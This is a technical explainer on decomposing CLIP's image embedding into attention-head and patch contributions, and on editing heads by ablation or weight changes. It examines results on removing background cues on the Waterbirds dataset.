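# Editing and Reusing CLIP Through Its Attention Heads and Image Patches

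## How CLIP's image embedding splits into head and patch contributions

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. It turns an image or a piece of text into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers, so that an image and a fitting caption get vectors pointing in similar directions. People use these embeddings to classify images, search image collections and describe images to other systems. In one common version of CLIP, the image embedding is a sum of many smaller vectors, each of which comes from a specific part of the network and a specific part of the image. A user can therefore edit the embedding without retraining the model, by leaving out some of these vectors or keeping only a few. Researchers have used these edits to remove misleading cues such as the background, to find images that share a single property, and to cut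 objects out of photographs.

### Two encoders and one space

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP from two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Both end in vectors of the same length, 768 numbers in the version that goes by the name ViT-L/14. The measure of agreement between an image $I$ and a text $t$ is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, that is, the dot product divided by the two lengths:

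$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},\qquad\text{where } a=M_{\text{image}}(I)\ \text{ and }\ b=M_{\text{text}}(t)$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP's image and text encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. For each batch, training compares every image with every text and adjusts the encoders to make the true pairs more similar and all other combinations less similar.

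The trained model can do zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into classes it was not specifically trained to recognise. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", runs the sentences through the text encoder, and picks the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image embedding. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples, none of which CLIP used.

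Once the list of classes is fixed, the text embeddings act as the weights of a linear classifier, as Radford and colleagues point out. The score of a class is the dot product of its text embedding and the image embedding, divided by their lengths. The length of the image embedding is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class scores highest. If the image embedding is a sum of vectors, the score for "dog" is the sum of those vectors' individual scores for "dog", because dot products distribute over addition. We can therefore see how much each vector contributed.

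### Inside the vision transformer

Radford and colleagues tried two designs for the image encoder, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) had adapted the transformer from language processing to images. The vision transformer cuts the image into square patches. ViT-L/14 cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the network adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The sum is a token, the unit that all later layers operate on.

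The network adds a class token to the 256 patch tokens. This token starts with the same learned values for every image and doesn't correspond to any part of the picture, but its final state becomes the image embedding. Any information the embedding contains about a particular image must therefore have reached the class token from the patches.

ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens. Each attention block has 16 heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector from the class token and a key vector from every token, then compares the query with the keys to produce attention weights, which are positive numbers that add up to 1. It also computes a value vector from every token, averages the values using these weights, and passes the average through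 an output map. The head does the same for each patch token, using that token's own query. The MLP block applies two linear maps, with a non-linear function between them, to each token separately.

Both blocks add their output to the existing tokens instead of overwriting them, which is called a residual connection. After the last layer, CLIP takes the class token, normalises it, and multiplies it by a learned projection matrix $P$, which maps the token's 1,024 numbers to the 768 of the shared space. The embedding does not use the final states of the patch tokens.

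### From the residual sum to single heads and patches

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, a paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024, used these properties to take the embedding apart. Write $Z^{l}$ for the tokens after layer $l$, and $\hat Z^{l}$ for their state between the attention and MLP blocks of that layer. Because each block adds its output, the final class token equals its starting value plus everything that the 24 attention blocks and 24 MLP blocks added to it. The projection $P$ is linear and can act on each summand separately:

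$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P\,[Z^{0}]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,[\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,[\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l})]_{\text{cls}}$$

MSA (multi-head self-attention) is the attention block, and the subscript picks out the class token.

The attention terms split further. Textbooks usually describe an attention block as stacking the results of all heads into one long vector and multiplying it by one output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study of language models, showed that this is the same as a sum of independent heads: cut the output matrix into blocks, one for each head, and the single product becomes a sum of products. They also separated the two things that a head does. The attention weights determine from which tokens information moves, while a fixed matrix, the product of the value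 map and the output map, determines what the head takes from a token and how it writes that to its destination. For the class token this gives

$$[\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{\text{cls}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

where $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ of layer $l$ gives to token $i$, $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ is the head's value-output matrix, and $z_i^{l-1}$ is the token as it enters the layer. Token 0 is the class token itself and tokens 1 to $N$ are the patches. The weights depend on the image in a complicated, non-linear way, but for any given image they are just numbers, and the equation holds exactly.

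Projecting one of these terms into the shared space gives its elementary building block, $c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$. ViT-L/14 has 24 × 16 × 257 of them, close to 99,000 vectors for each image. It helps to picture them in a table with a row for every head and a column for every token. The total of a row is a head contribution, and the total of a column is a patch contribution:

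$$c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}=\sum_{i=0}^{N}c_{i,l,h}\qquad\qquad c_{\text{patch}}^{i}=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}c_{i,l,h}$$

The 384 head contributions and the 257 column totals add up the same cells, so they have the same grand total, which is everything that attention adds directly to the embedding. Each is also a vector in the shared image-text space, so its dot product with the embedding of "a photo of a dog" measures how far that head, or that place in the image, pushes the image embedding towards that description.

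A patch contribution is defined by the token position that a vector came from on its way to the class token, so it is not quite the contribution of the pixels in that patch. By layer 20 or so, attention in the earlier layers has already mixed information from other patches into the token at that position. The algebra therefore does not guarantee that these vectors still match the visible content of their patches, and why they should is an empirical matter.

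Before the projection, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the class token's 1,024 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. This operation is not linear, because the mean and standard deviation depend on the complete sum. Gandelsman and colleagues record the two values while the network processes the image and treat them as constants. They then merge the multiplication into $P$ and divide the remaining additive term equally among all the $c_{i,l,h}$. The sum stays exact for that image, but if someone later deletes a summand, the recorded scale is still the one from the unedited sum. The blocks also normalise their inputs, but that only changes the $z_i^{l-1}$ that enters the formula.

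How well the method transfers to other image encoders depends on the type of attention they use. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) notes that the formula does not apply directly to transformers with other kinds of attention, such as windowed attention. The convolutional versions of CLIP end in a single attention layer that pools the image, and *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) splits that layer by head and token in the same way.

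### Why the last four attention layers are enough

The full sum also contains the MLP terms and the starting value of the class token, which have no row or column in the table of heads and tokens. Gandelsman and colleagues tested whether these matter by mean-ablation, which replaces a term by its average over a set of images, and then measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet again. They used OpenCLIP models, open reproductions of CLIP. Their results for the MLP terms, for the vectors that the class token passes to itself through attention, and for both at once were as follows (accuracy in per cent):

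| Model | Unchanged | MLP terms averaged | Class token's own term averaged | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 69.37 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.38 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.89 | 76.29 |

Replacing all 24 MLP terms in ViT-L/14 with their averages lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. Doing the same to every attention layer except the last four hardly changes accuracy, but including those four makes it collapse. This leaves 64 heads to study in ViT-L/14, and nearly all of their contribution comes from the image patches.

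Averaging a component's output over images keeps whatever the component adds to every image. The small loss therefore means that the MLP terms hardly vary between images in ways that matter for ImageNet classes, though the terms themselves could still be large. A task that depends on other visual information might rely on other layers, and the ImageNet test would not reveal this.

The test measures only a component's direct effect, meaning what it adds to the final embedding itself, so the MLPs and early layers may still be important. A component also has indirect effects, because later layers take its output as part of their input. In the follow-up paper *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) traced one such route, from a single MLP neuron through all later attention heads to the embedding. In ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP with 12 layers,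 they replaced everything that the layer 9 neurons send along this route with its average, and ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they instead replaced the neurons' activations with their averages and let the rest of the network respond, accuracy was 52.3%. They attribute the gap to self-repair, in which later components make up for a missing one. In ViT-L/14 the largest drop was smaller, and the drops were spread over more layers.

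Much of the information that late heads write to the class token was computed earlier, partly by MLPs, and stored in the tokens those heads read. The decomposition attributes information to the head that moved it to the class token, regardless of which layer produced it. This convention is useful for editing the embedding, because the information can still be changed at the head's contribution, but it is a poor guide to where in the network CLIP detects, for example, a beach.

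### Labelling heads with TextSpan

A head's contribution to an image's embedding is a vector of 768 numbers, which nobody can interpret by inspection. TextSpan, an algorithm by Gandelsman and colleagues, describes each head in words. It takes one head's contributions to many images and a pool of 3,498 short descriptions written by ChatGPT. It computes the dot product of every description's text embedding with every contribution and selects the description whose dot products vary most across the images. It then removes that description's direction from the contributions and from the remaining descriptions, so that the next choice has to explain the remaining variation, and repeats this up to 60 times. For some heads of ViT-L/14, the first descriptions selected have an obvious common theme. Head 11 of layer 22 (L22.H11, with layers and heads counted from zero) gets "A charcoal gray color",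 "Sepia-toned photograph" and "Minimalist white backdrop", and the researchers labelled it a colour head. L23.H10 gets "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people" and "An image of the number 3", so they labelled it "counting". L21.H11 gets descriptions that mention the Arizona desert, Alberta and Rio de Janeiro, so it counts as a head for geographic location.

Together, the heads' descriptions preserve most of the model's classification accuracy. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each late head's contribution with its projection onto that head's 60 descriptions, and replaced all the other terms in the embedding with their averages. ViT-L/14 then reached 72.77% on ImageNet, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. Pools of common English words and random vectors both gave lower accuracy than the ChatGPT sentences at every number of descriptions the researchers tested.

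This is good evidence that the 60 directions together preserve the relevant information, and weaker evidence for the one-word labels. The algorithm can only choose descriptions from its pool, and after a first look at the results the researchers had ChatGPT write more sentences for patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters, which must make those themes easier to find. The labels also oversimplify what the heads do. The counting head responds to the number of people in a picture and, judging by its descriptions, to written numerals too. Several heads can also share a property. Colours fill the top five descriptions of L21.H0, L21.H9, L22.H10 and L22.H11, and at least three heads have lists made up almost entirely of places.

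Many of the 64 heads have no clear role. For example, the top descriptions of L20.H1 include the Seychelles, Saudi Arabia, "Muted urban tones" and "Man-made pattern". Gandelsman and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the head may not correspond to any coherent property, the pool of descriptions may lack the right one, or several heads may have a role only in combination. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* suggests more simply that each head in the convolutional models must encode several concepts, because a network has few heads compared with the number of concepts it has to represent. Model size also seems to matter. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied TextSpan to six models from OpenAI and OpenCLIP and found that the heads of the larger ones were generally easier to interpret.

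Gandelsman and colleagues read the lists of descriptions and assigned roles to heads by hand, using their own judgement. They used these annotations to choose which heads to delete, and the deletions raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%.

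## What it means to remove a head's contribution

Researchers can remove an attention head, or part of one, from CLIP in four ways. They can replace its contribution in the final sum, switch the head off while the network runs, reduce its attention weights, or change its learned weights. These methods differ mainly in whether the change affects later layers.

| Edit | What later layers receive | Data the edit itself needs | How to undo it |
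|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the head contribution after the run | Unchanged tokens | None for zeros, a set of unlabelled images for an average | Put the stored contribution back |
| Forward-pass ablation | Tokens without the head's usual output | None for zeros, other images for an average | Run the image again with the head on |
| Turning attention weights down | Tokens with less image information from that head | None | Run the image again with the usual attention weights |
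| Editing the learned weights | Tokens without whatever the edit removed | None | Restore a saved copy of the weights |

Choosing which heads to edit is a separate step and can take more data.

Gandelsman and colleagues replace head contributions after the run. If $M(I)$ is the embedding of image $I$, the edited embedding is

$$M'(I)=M(I)-c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}(I)+m$$

where $m$ is the same vector for every image: the head's average contribution in mean-ablation, and zero in zero-ablation. All other terms in the sum keep their values. Anyone who stores the 64 late head contributions of each image can therefore try any combination of heads without running the network again.

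Forward-pass ablation makes the same substitution inside the network, at the head's layer. A head adds a vector to every patch token as well as to the class token, so later layers receive changed versions of both.

In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep the head but reduce its attention to the image patches. They multiply its attention weights for all patches by 0.1, then rescale all the weights to sum to 1, which gives the class token a larger share. The effect depends on the head's original attention. If the patches start with 90% of the weight, they end up with about 47% (0.09/0.19), and if they start with 50%, they end up with about 9%. Even a head with almost no weight left on the patches still passes on the class token's own value, which can contain image information from earlier layers.

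Editing a head's learned weights usually means changing its value-output matrix. The change affects every image and every task until someone restores the old weights.

### A worked example

The Waterbirds dataset combines photographs of birds with land and water backgrounds, and the task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The score is the dot product of the image embedding with the text embedding for "waterbird" minus the one for "landbird", each scaled to length 1. A positive score means waterbird and a negative score means landbird. The score is a sum over the same parts as the image embedding. Suppose one head responds to the bird, another responds to the place, and "rest" covers everything else. In this example, whose numbers are invented, the place head's average score is −0.1.

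| Image | Bird head | Place head | Rest | Total | Total with place head at −0.1 | Original total minus 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | −0.4 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.2 (wrong) | −0.6 (right) | −0.1 (right) |
| Waterbird on water, bird unclear | −0.1 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.5 (right) | −0.3 (wrong) | +0.2 (right) |
| Waterbird on land, bird clear | +0.8 | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.2 (right) | +0.6 (right) | −0.1 (wrong) |

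The landbird on water scores +0.2 because the water contributes more to the score than the bird does. Setting the place head to its average of −0.1 gives −0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.6, and the model now classifies the image correctly. In the second image, the bird head contributes slightly toward the wrong class, perhaps because the bird is small or blurred, and only the water makes the total positive. The same edit lowers that image's score from +0.5 to −0.3, so the model now misclassifies it.

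Removing a spurious cue also removes any useful evidence it provides. Water is decent evidence for a waterbird in ordinary photographs, and the edit discards that evidence for every image. In Gandelsman and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on waterbirds over water fell in all three models after the edit. Whether the edit is worthwhile depends on how often the cue and the class agree in the images the user cares about.

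### Mean, zero and the choice of dataset

Mean-ablation and zero-ablation both remove everything in the head's contribution that varies between images. They differ only in the constant they leave. In a two-class task, this constant adds the same amount to every image's score, which has the same effect as moving the threshold between the classes.

A shift of this kind can change decisions without removing any information. The last column of the table subtracts 0.3 from each original total without changing the place head. The shifted scores classify both images on water correctly, including the landbird that the model originally misclassified. The shift preserves the order of the scores, and adding 0.3 back would restore every decision. However, the shifted score misclassifies the waterbird on land, which mean-ablation classifies correctly. An edit can therefore raise accuracy on the worst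 group partly by moving the threshold, so a careful test would compare it with the unedited model at its best threshold. With more than two classes, the constant vector adds a different fixed amount to each class's score.

The dataset used to compute the average matters for the same reason. Suppose the place head scores +0.7 on water and −0.5 on land. Its average is −0.1 if a third of the images show water, and +0.1 if half of them do. If the other components' scores for an image add up to +0.05, the image is classified as a landbird with the first average and a waterbird with the second. If all the images show water, the average is +0.7, and the edit leaves the landbird on water misclassified.

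Gandelsman and colleagues averaged over ImageNet's validation images when they tested whole layers, but they do not name the set they used for the bird images. They call the bird edit mean-ablation in the main text and zeroing in an appendix caption. For Locate-Then-Correct, the method in *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) averaged over the dataset they were evaluating, so an image's edited score depends on which other images are in the test.

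Yeo and colleagues found no difference between mean-ablation and zero-ablation. One would expect this if the average contribution of the heads they removed favoured neither class by much, but it may not hold for every choice of heads. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) repeated Gandelsman and colleagues' removal of place heads from ViT-L/14, using zeros, and reached 68.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with the published 72.9%. The different replacement value could explain the gap, but so could other differences between the two set-ups.

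### How later layers compensate

The performance drop from switching off a head during the forward pass may understate the head's contribution, because later layers can compensate. Most of the evidence for this self-repair comes from language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output for other prompts, and tracked the score of the word that the intact model ranked highest. After they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to that word. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top word's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

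Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that language models from several families compensate when a single head is removed. They compared the head's direct effect with the score the model lost when they replaced the head's output. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the model loses only 0.2, later components have made up 0.3. The amount of compensation varied widely from word to word, and on some words the model did better without the head.

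Part of the compensation comes from components that had been cancelling the head's output. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a score and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7. If the head is removed, the neurons no longer subtract the 0.7, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons often accounted for much of this effect, and that these neurons varied by prompt. Attention heads can also compensate in this way. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that in the language model GPT-2 Small, after three heads that copy names were removed, two later heads that suppress copying accounted for 39% of the compensation.

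Layer normalisation also compensates for a missing head, because the standard deviation it divides by usually shrinks and the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They recommend either avoiding zero-ablation, which changes the size of the final state most, or holding the divisor fixed. In CLIP, changing the final divisor should seldom affect which class wins, because it scales all class scores by the same factor, apart from a learned constant.

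There is less evidence of self-repair in CLIP. The neuron experiment on ViT-B/32 suggested it, but that experiment concerned MLP neurons, not attention heads. A head's position should also matter, since only later components can compensate for its removal. In ViT-L/14, a head in layer 20 has three more attention layers after it, while a head in layer 23 has only one MLP block and the final normalisation.

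Replacing a head's contribution after the run avoids this problem. The later layers have already run with the head in place, so the score changes by exactly the difference between the old contribution and the new constant. But the head's indirect influence stays in the embedding. If a place head in layer 20 adds information about water to the tokens, some of what later heads and MLPs add may also depend on that information. Gandelsman and colleagues list ignoring these indirect effects as a limitation of their analysis.

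The head's remaining influence through later layers can overcorrect the score. Suppose later neurons in CLIP cancel 0.5 of the place head's +0.7, leaving a net effect of +0.2. Replacing the +0.7 with zero leaves the −0.5 in place, so water would now count as evidence for a landbird. Forward-pass ablation would remove both, but it would also trigger any other compensation the network is capable of.

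### Editing the weights

Gentile and colleagues edit parts of heads through a method called SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads). It applies singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple parts, to each head's value-output matrix. In ViT-L/14 this gives 64 parts for each head. Ignoring normalisation, the head turns a token $z$ into

$$\sum_{j=1}^{64}\sigma_j\,\langle u_j,z\rangle\,v_j$$

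before the attention weights apply. The vector $u_j$ is a direction that the head picks up from the token, $v_j$ is the direction that it adds to the destination, and the singular value $\sigma_j$ is the strength of the link between them. Setting $\sigma_j$ to zero removes one such link and leaves the other 63 in place.

To find out what each part does, Gentile and colleagues project $v_j$ into the shared image-text space and express it as a combination of a few entries from ConceptNet, a database of more than a million concepts. The algorithm chooses entries that reconstruct the vector and resemble each other, which makes the result easier to read. One part of L21.H11, a head TextSpan had associated with geographic locations, gets "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "sandiego". A part of L23.H8 gets several shades of red. These descriptions are more specific than a single label for a whole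 head.

The SITH paper describes the method as data-free, and the decomposition uses only the weights. The translation into words does depend slightly on images, because it subtracts an average image embedding, computed over a large photo collection, to correct for a general offset between CLIP's image and text embeddings.

For Waterbirds, Gentile and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to rate how strongly each of the 4,096 parts in the last four layers related to backgrounds or locations, on a scale from 1 to 5. They set the singular value to zero for every part with a rating of 3 or more. The accuracies in per cent were:

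| ViT-L/14 | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Same number of random parts removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads set to zero | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Selected parts removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

Removing parts at random, as a control, does not produce the gain. The advantage over removing whole heads is modest, and it holds only when those heads are replaced with zeros, not against the 72.9% published earlier. Setting singular values to zero is also zero-ablation, so some of the gain could come from a shift in the threshold between the two classes.

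Weight edits had much less effect on other tasks. Gentile and colleagues tried to make CLIP return safe results for queries that involve nudity, violence and similar content. They set singular values strongly related to such content to zero and moderately related ones to −1, which reverses the direction that the head adds. With unsafe text queries, the matching safe image appeared among the top ten results 29.5% of the time, up from 29.3% before the edit. With unsafe image queries, the rate for the matching safe text rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. Safe-CLIP, a version of OpenAI's CLIP fine-tuned for this purpose, reached 46.3% with text queries and 62.3% with image queries.

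They also tried strengthening the parts related to a task's class names and weakening the others to no less than 0.8 times their original strength. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on a flower dataset, from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft and from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures, while random scaling slightly lowered all three. The large gain came on the task where a known, separable cue caused the errors.

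## Removing place heads on the Waterbirds dataset

Researchers can use Waterbirds to test whether removing heads makes CLIP rely less on the background, because the background in some of the dataset's images points to the wrong answer. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the dataset by combining birds from photographs in Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 with backgrounds from scene photographs in Places. They placed both classes of bird on both kinds of background, which gives four groups: landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

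Most of the training images show a bird in its usual surroundings. Yeo and colleagues count 240 mismatched images among the 4,795, which is 5%, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land. A model trained on this set can be right most of the time by looking at the background alone. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on it. The network classified 97.3% of new images correctly when these came in the same mix as the training images, but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst. To catch such models, they report worst-group accuracy next to the average over all images. If $\mathrm{acc}_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$, $n_g$ is the number of images in the group and $N$ is the total number of images, then

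$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_g \mathrm{acc}_g\qquad\qquad \text{overall accuracy}=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,\mathrm{acc}_g$$

*Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) points out that the test set has a different mix of groups from the training set. Its 5,794 images include 2,255 landbirds on each background and 642 waterbirds on each background. Half of the images, 2,897, show a bird on a mismatched background, as Yeo and colleagues report. Always answering "landbird" would score 77.8% overall but misclassify every waterbird, so overall accuracy on Waterbirds is hard to interpret without the group results.

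Zero-shot CLIP was not trained on Waterbirds, so its dependence on the background must come from the image-text pairs it was trained on, where ducks presumably tend to appear on ponds. This affects which group it classifies least accurately. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022) reports that classifiers trained on Waterbirds usually do worst on waterbirds on land, the group with the fewest training examples. Zero-shot ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 do worst on landbirds on water.

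### The 2023 experiment

Gandelsman and colleagues chose which heads to remove by reading the descriptions that TextSpan, their head-labelling algorithm, had produced for the heads in the last four layers. They marked every head that seemed to specialise in "geolocation" or "image-location", without using results on the bird images. In ViT-L/14, L22.H13 is a clear case of geolocation, with descriptions that name Thailand, the Netherlands and Spain. L22.H2, which they titled "Locations", has descriptions such as "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" and "Tranquil boating on a lake". They then replaced the direct contributions of all the marked heads and classified the Waterbirds test images zero-shot.

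As a control, they removed ten heads at random, did this five times for each model, and reported the highest worst-group accuracy of the five trials. The worst-group accuracies in per cent were:

| Model | Unedited | Place heads removed | Ten random heads removed, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 57.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | 43.3 | 37.0 |

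Removing the place heads raised worst-group accuracy by 25.2 percentage points in ViT-L/14, 11.9 in ViT-B/16 and 6.1 in ViT-H/14. It is unclear whether Gandelsman and colleagues used averages or zeros as replacement values, and the choice could change these numbers somewhat.

### How much of the gain is specific to the place heads

Removing the place heads gained more than the best random removal, by 15.2 points in ViT-L/14, 5.2 in ViT-B/16 and 6.3 in ViT-H/14. The best random removal still gained 10.0 points in ViT-L/14, 40% of the gain from removing the place heads. In ViT-B/16 it gained 6.7 points, more than half of the 11.9 gained by removing the place heads. In ViT-H/14 none of the five random removals beat the unedited model.

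These margins probably understate the difference between place heads and typical random heads, because the control result is the best of five random trials. If random removals do not help on average and their results are normally distributed around the unedited accuracy, the best of five would be expected to lie about 1.16 standard deviations above it. For ViT-L/14, a best result of +10.0 points then corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8.6 points, and the place heads' gain would be almost three standard deviations. For ViT-B/16, the gain would be about two, which is much less convincing. These are rough estimates from a single number per model. The average and spread of the five trials would give a firmer answer, but Gandelsman and colleagues report only the best.

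The random draws may also have included some place heads. In ViT-L/14, at least seven of the 64 late heads have top-five lists that contain only places or scenes. The paper does not specify whether the ten random heads came from these 64. If they did, each draw had about a 71% chance of including at least one of the seven, and at least one of the five draws almost certainly did. Part of the best random gain could then come from removing place heads.

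Another possibility is that some heads do more harm than good on many tasks. Lin and colleagues turned down the attention of each of the 144 heads in a ViT-B version of CLIP, one at a time, and tested each resulting model on a retrieval task. Some models beat the original by up to 1.2% in mean recall, a measure of how often the right item is among the top results. Turning down all the individually harmful heads together helped further. These gains are much smaller than the ten points on Waterbirds, but the tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison.

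By contrast, when Gentile and colleagues removed random parts of heads from ViT-L/14 by editing its weights, worst-group accuracy fell by almost three points. Together, the controls make it unlikely that removing heads at random explains the gain in ViT-L/14. The evidence for ViT-B/16 is weaker. Gandelsman and colleagues do not state how many heads they labelled as place heads, so it is unclear whether the control of ten random heads roughly matched that number.

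### Accuracy in the four groups

Gandelsman and colleagues also published the accuracy for each group before and after the edit. The last row gives the overall accuracy, recomputed from these figures and the group sizes. All numbers are percentages.

| Group (test images) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land (2,255) | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |
| Landbird on water (2,255) | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
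| Waterbird on water (642) | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbird on land (642) | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Overall, as published | 76.7 → 83.8 | 73.1 → 84.2 | 77.0 → 84.1 |
| Overall, recomputed | 71.7 → 77.0 | 73.1 → 84.1 | 77.0 → 84.1 |

Both mismatched groups improved in every model. A threshold shift alone could not have done this, because it would raise accuracy for one type of bird on both backgrounds and lower it for the other. So the edit did reduce CLIP's reliance on the background, even if a threshold shift contributed to the change in some groups.

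ViT-L/14 improved the most and lost the least. Its accuracy fell by one point on waterbirds on water and did not change on landbirds on land. The background still matters after the edit. The unedited model was 47.1 points less accurate on landbirds on water than on landbirds on land, and the edit reduced this gap to 22.0 points. For waterbirds, the gap fell from 26.9 to 14.3 points. By this rough measure, about half of the background's influence remains. It may come from heads without a place label, from the MLP terms, or from information that the place heads passed to later layers. Replacing the heads' contributions after the run does not remove that information.

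The other two models lost more accuracy on waterbirds on water, where the background had been helping. ViT-B/16 fell from 86.1% to 80.5%, and ViT-H/14 fell from 69.8% to 62.3%. After the edit, ViT-B/16 was slightly more accurate on waterbirds on land than on water.

In ViT-H/14, worst-group accuracy understates the effect of the edit. Accuracy rose by 16.9 points on landbirds on water, but by only 6.1 on waterbirds on land, the worst group. The unedited model already answered "landbird" too often, since it recognised fewer than 70% of waterbirds even on water, and removing information about places does not correct this general bias. Lowering the threshold for answering "waterbird" would probably have raised worst-group accuracy with or without the edit, but Gandelsman and colleagues do not report results at other thresholds.

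The overall accuracy follows from the group figures. For the unedited ViT-L/14,

$$\frac{2255\,(94.8+47.7)+642\,(93.1+66.2)}{5794}\approx 73.1$$

which matches the published value. The recomputed values for ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 agree with the published ones within rounding. This also supports the group sizes, because in ViT-H/14 the two classes have such different accuracies that another share of landbirds would give a clearly different total.

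For ViT-B/16, the group accuracies imply an overall accuracy of 71.7% before the edit and 77.0% after it, but the published overall values are 76.7% and 83.8%. Rounding cannot explain a difference of five to seven points, so either one of the two tables contains an error for this model or the tables come from different runs. Yeo and colleagues later measured 72.1% and 76.7% for the same type of model and edit, which suggests that the group figures are correct. In that case, the overall gain is 5.3 points instead of 7.1, and the edited model still scores slightly below a program that always answers "landbird".

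The overall gains also depend on each group's share of the test set. In ViT-L/14, landbirds on water account for 9.8 of the 11.0 points gained, because they make up 39% of the test images and their accuracy rose the most. The same edit would raise overall accuracy by less on a test set where they were less common.

### The 2025 re-run

Yeo and colleagues used the removal of hand-labelled place heads as a baseline for their own method. They tested the same three sizes of OpenCLIP model on the same 5,794 images:

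| Model | Worst group, 2023 | Worst group, 2025 | Overall, 2023 | Overall, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 49.7 → 62.3 | 71.7 → 77.0 (recomputed) | 72.1 → 76.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 44.5 → 61.8 | 73.1 → 84.2 | 72.3 → 78.5 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 50.3 → 58.7 | 77.0 → 84.1 | 69.5 → 71.5 |

The edit again raised worst-group accuracy in all three models. The gains in ViT-B/16 (12.6 points) and ViT-H/14 (8.4 points) were slightly larger than in 2023. The gain in ViT-L/14, the model with the headline result, was smaller, at 17.3 points instead of 25.2, and its overall accuracy rose by 6.2 points instead of 11.1.

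One likely reason is that the two papers removed different heads. Someone has to pick the place heads by reading the lists of descriptions, and neither paper prints its selection for this experiment. Readers could disagree about whether to remove L20.H8 and L21.H13. The top five descriptions of L20.H8 are Rioja, Borneo, "Vibrant urban energy", Icelandic glaciers and an oceanside scene. Those of L21.H13 are a rural farmhouse, a fishing port, Liechtenstein, the Everglades and a motorsport race.

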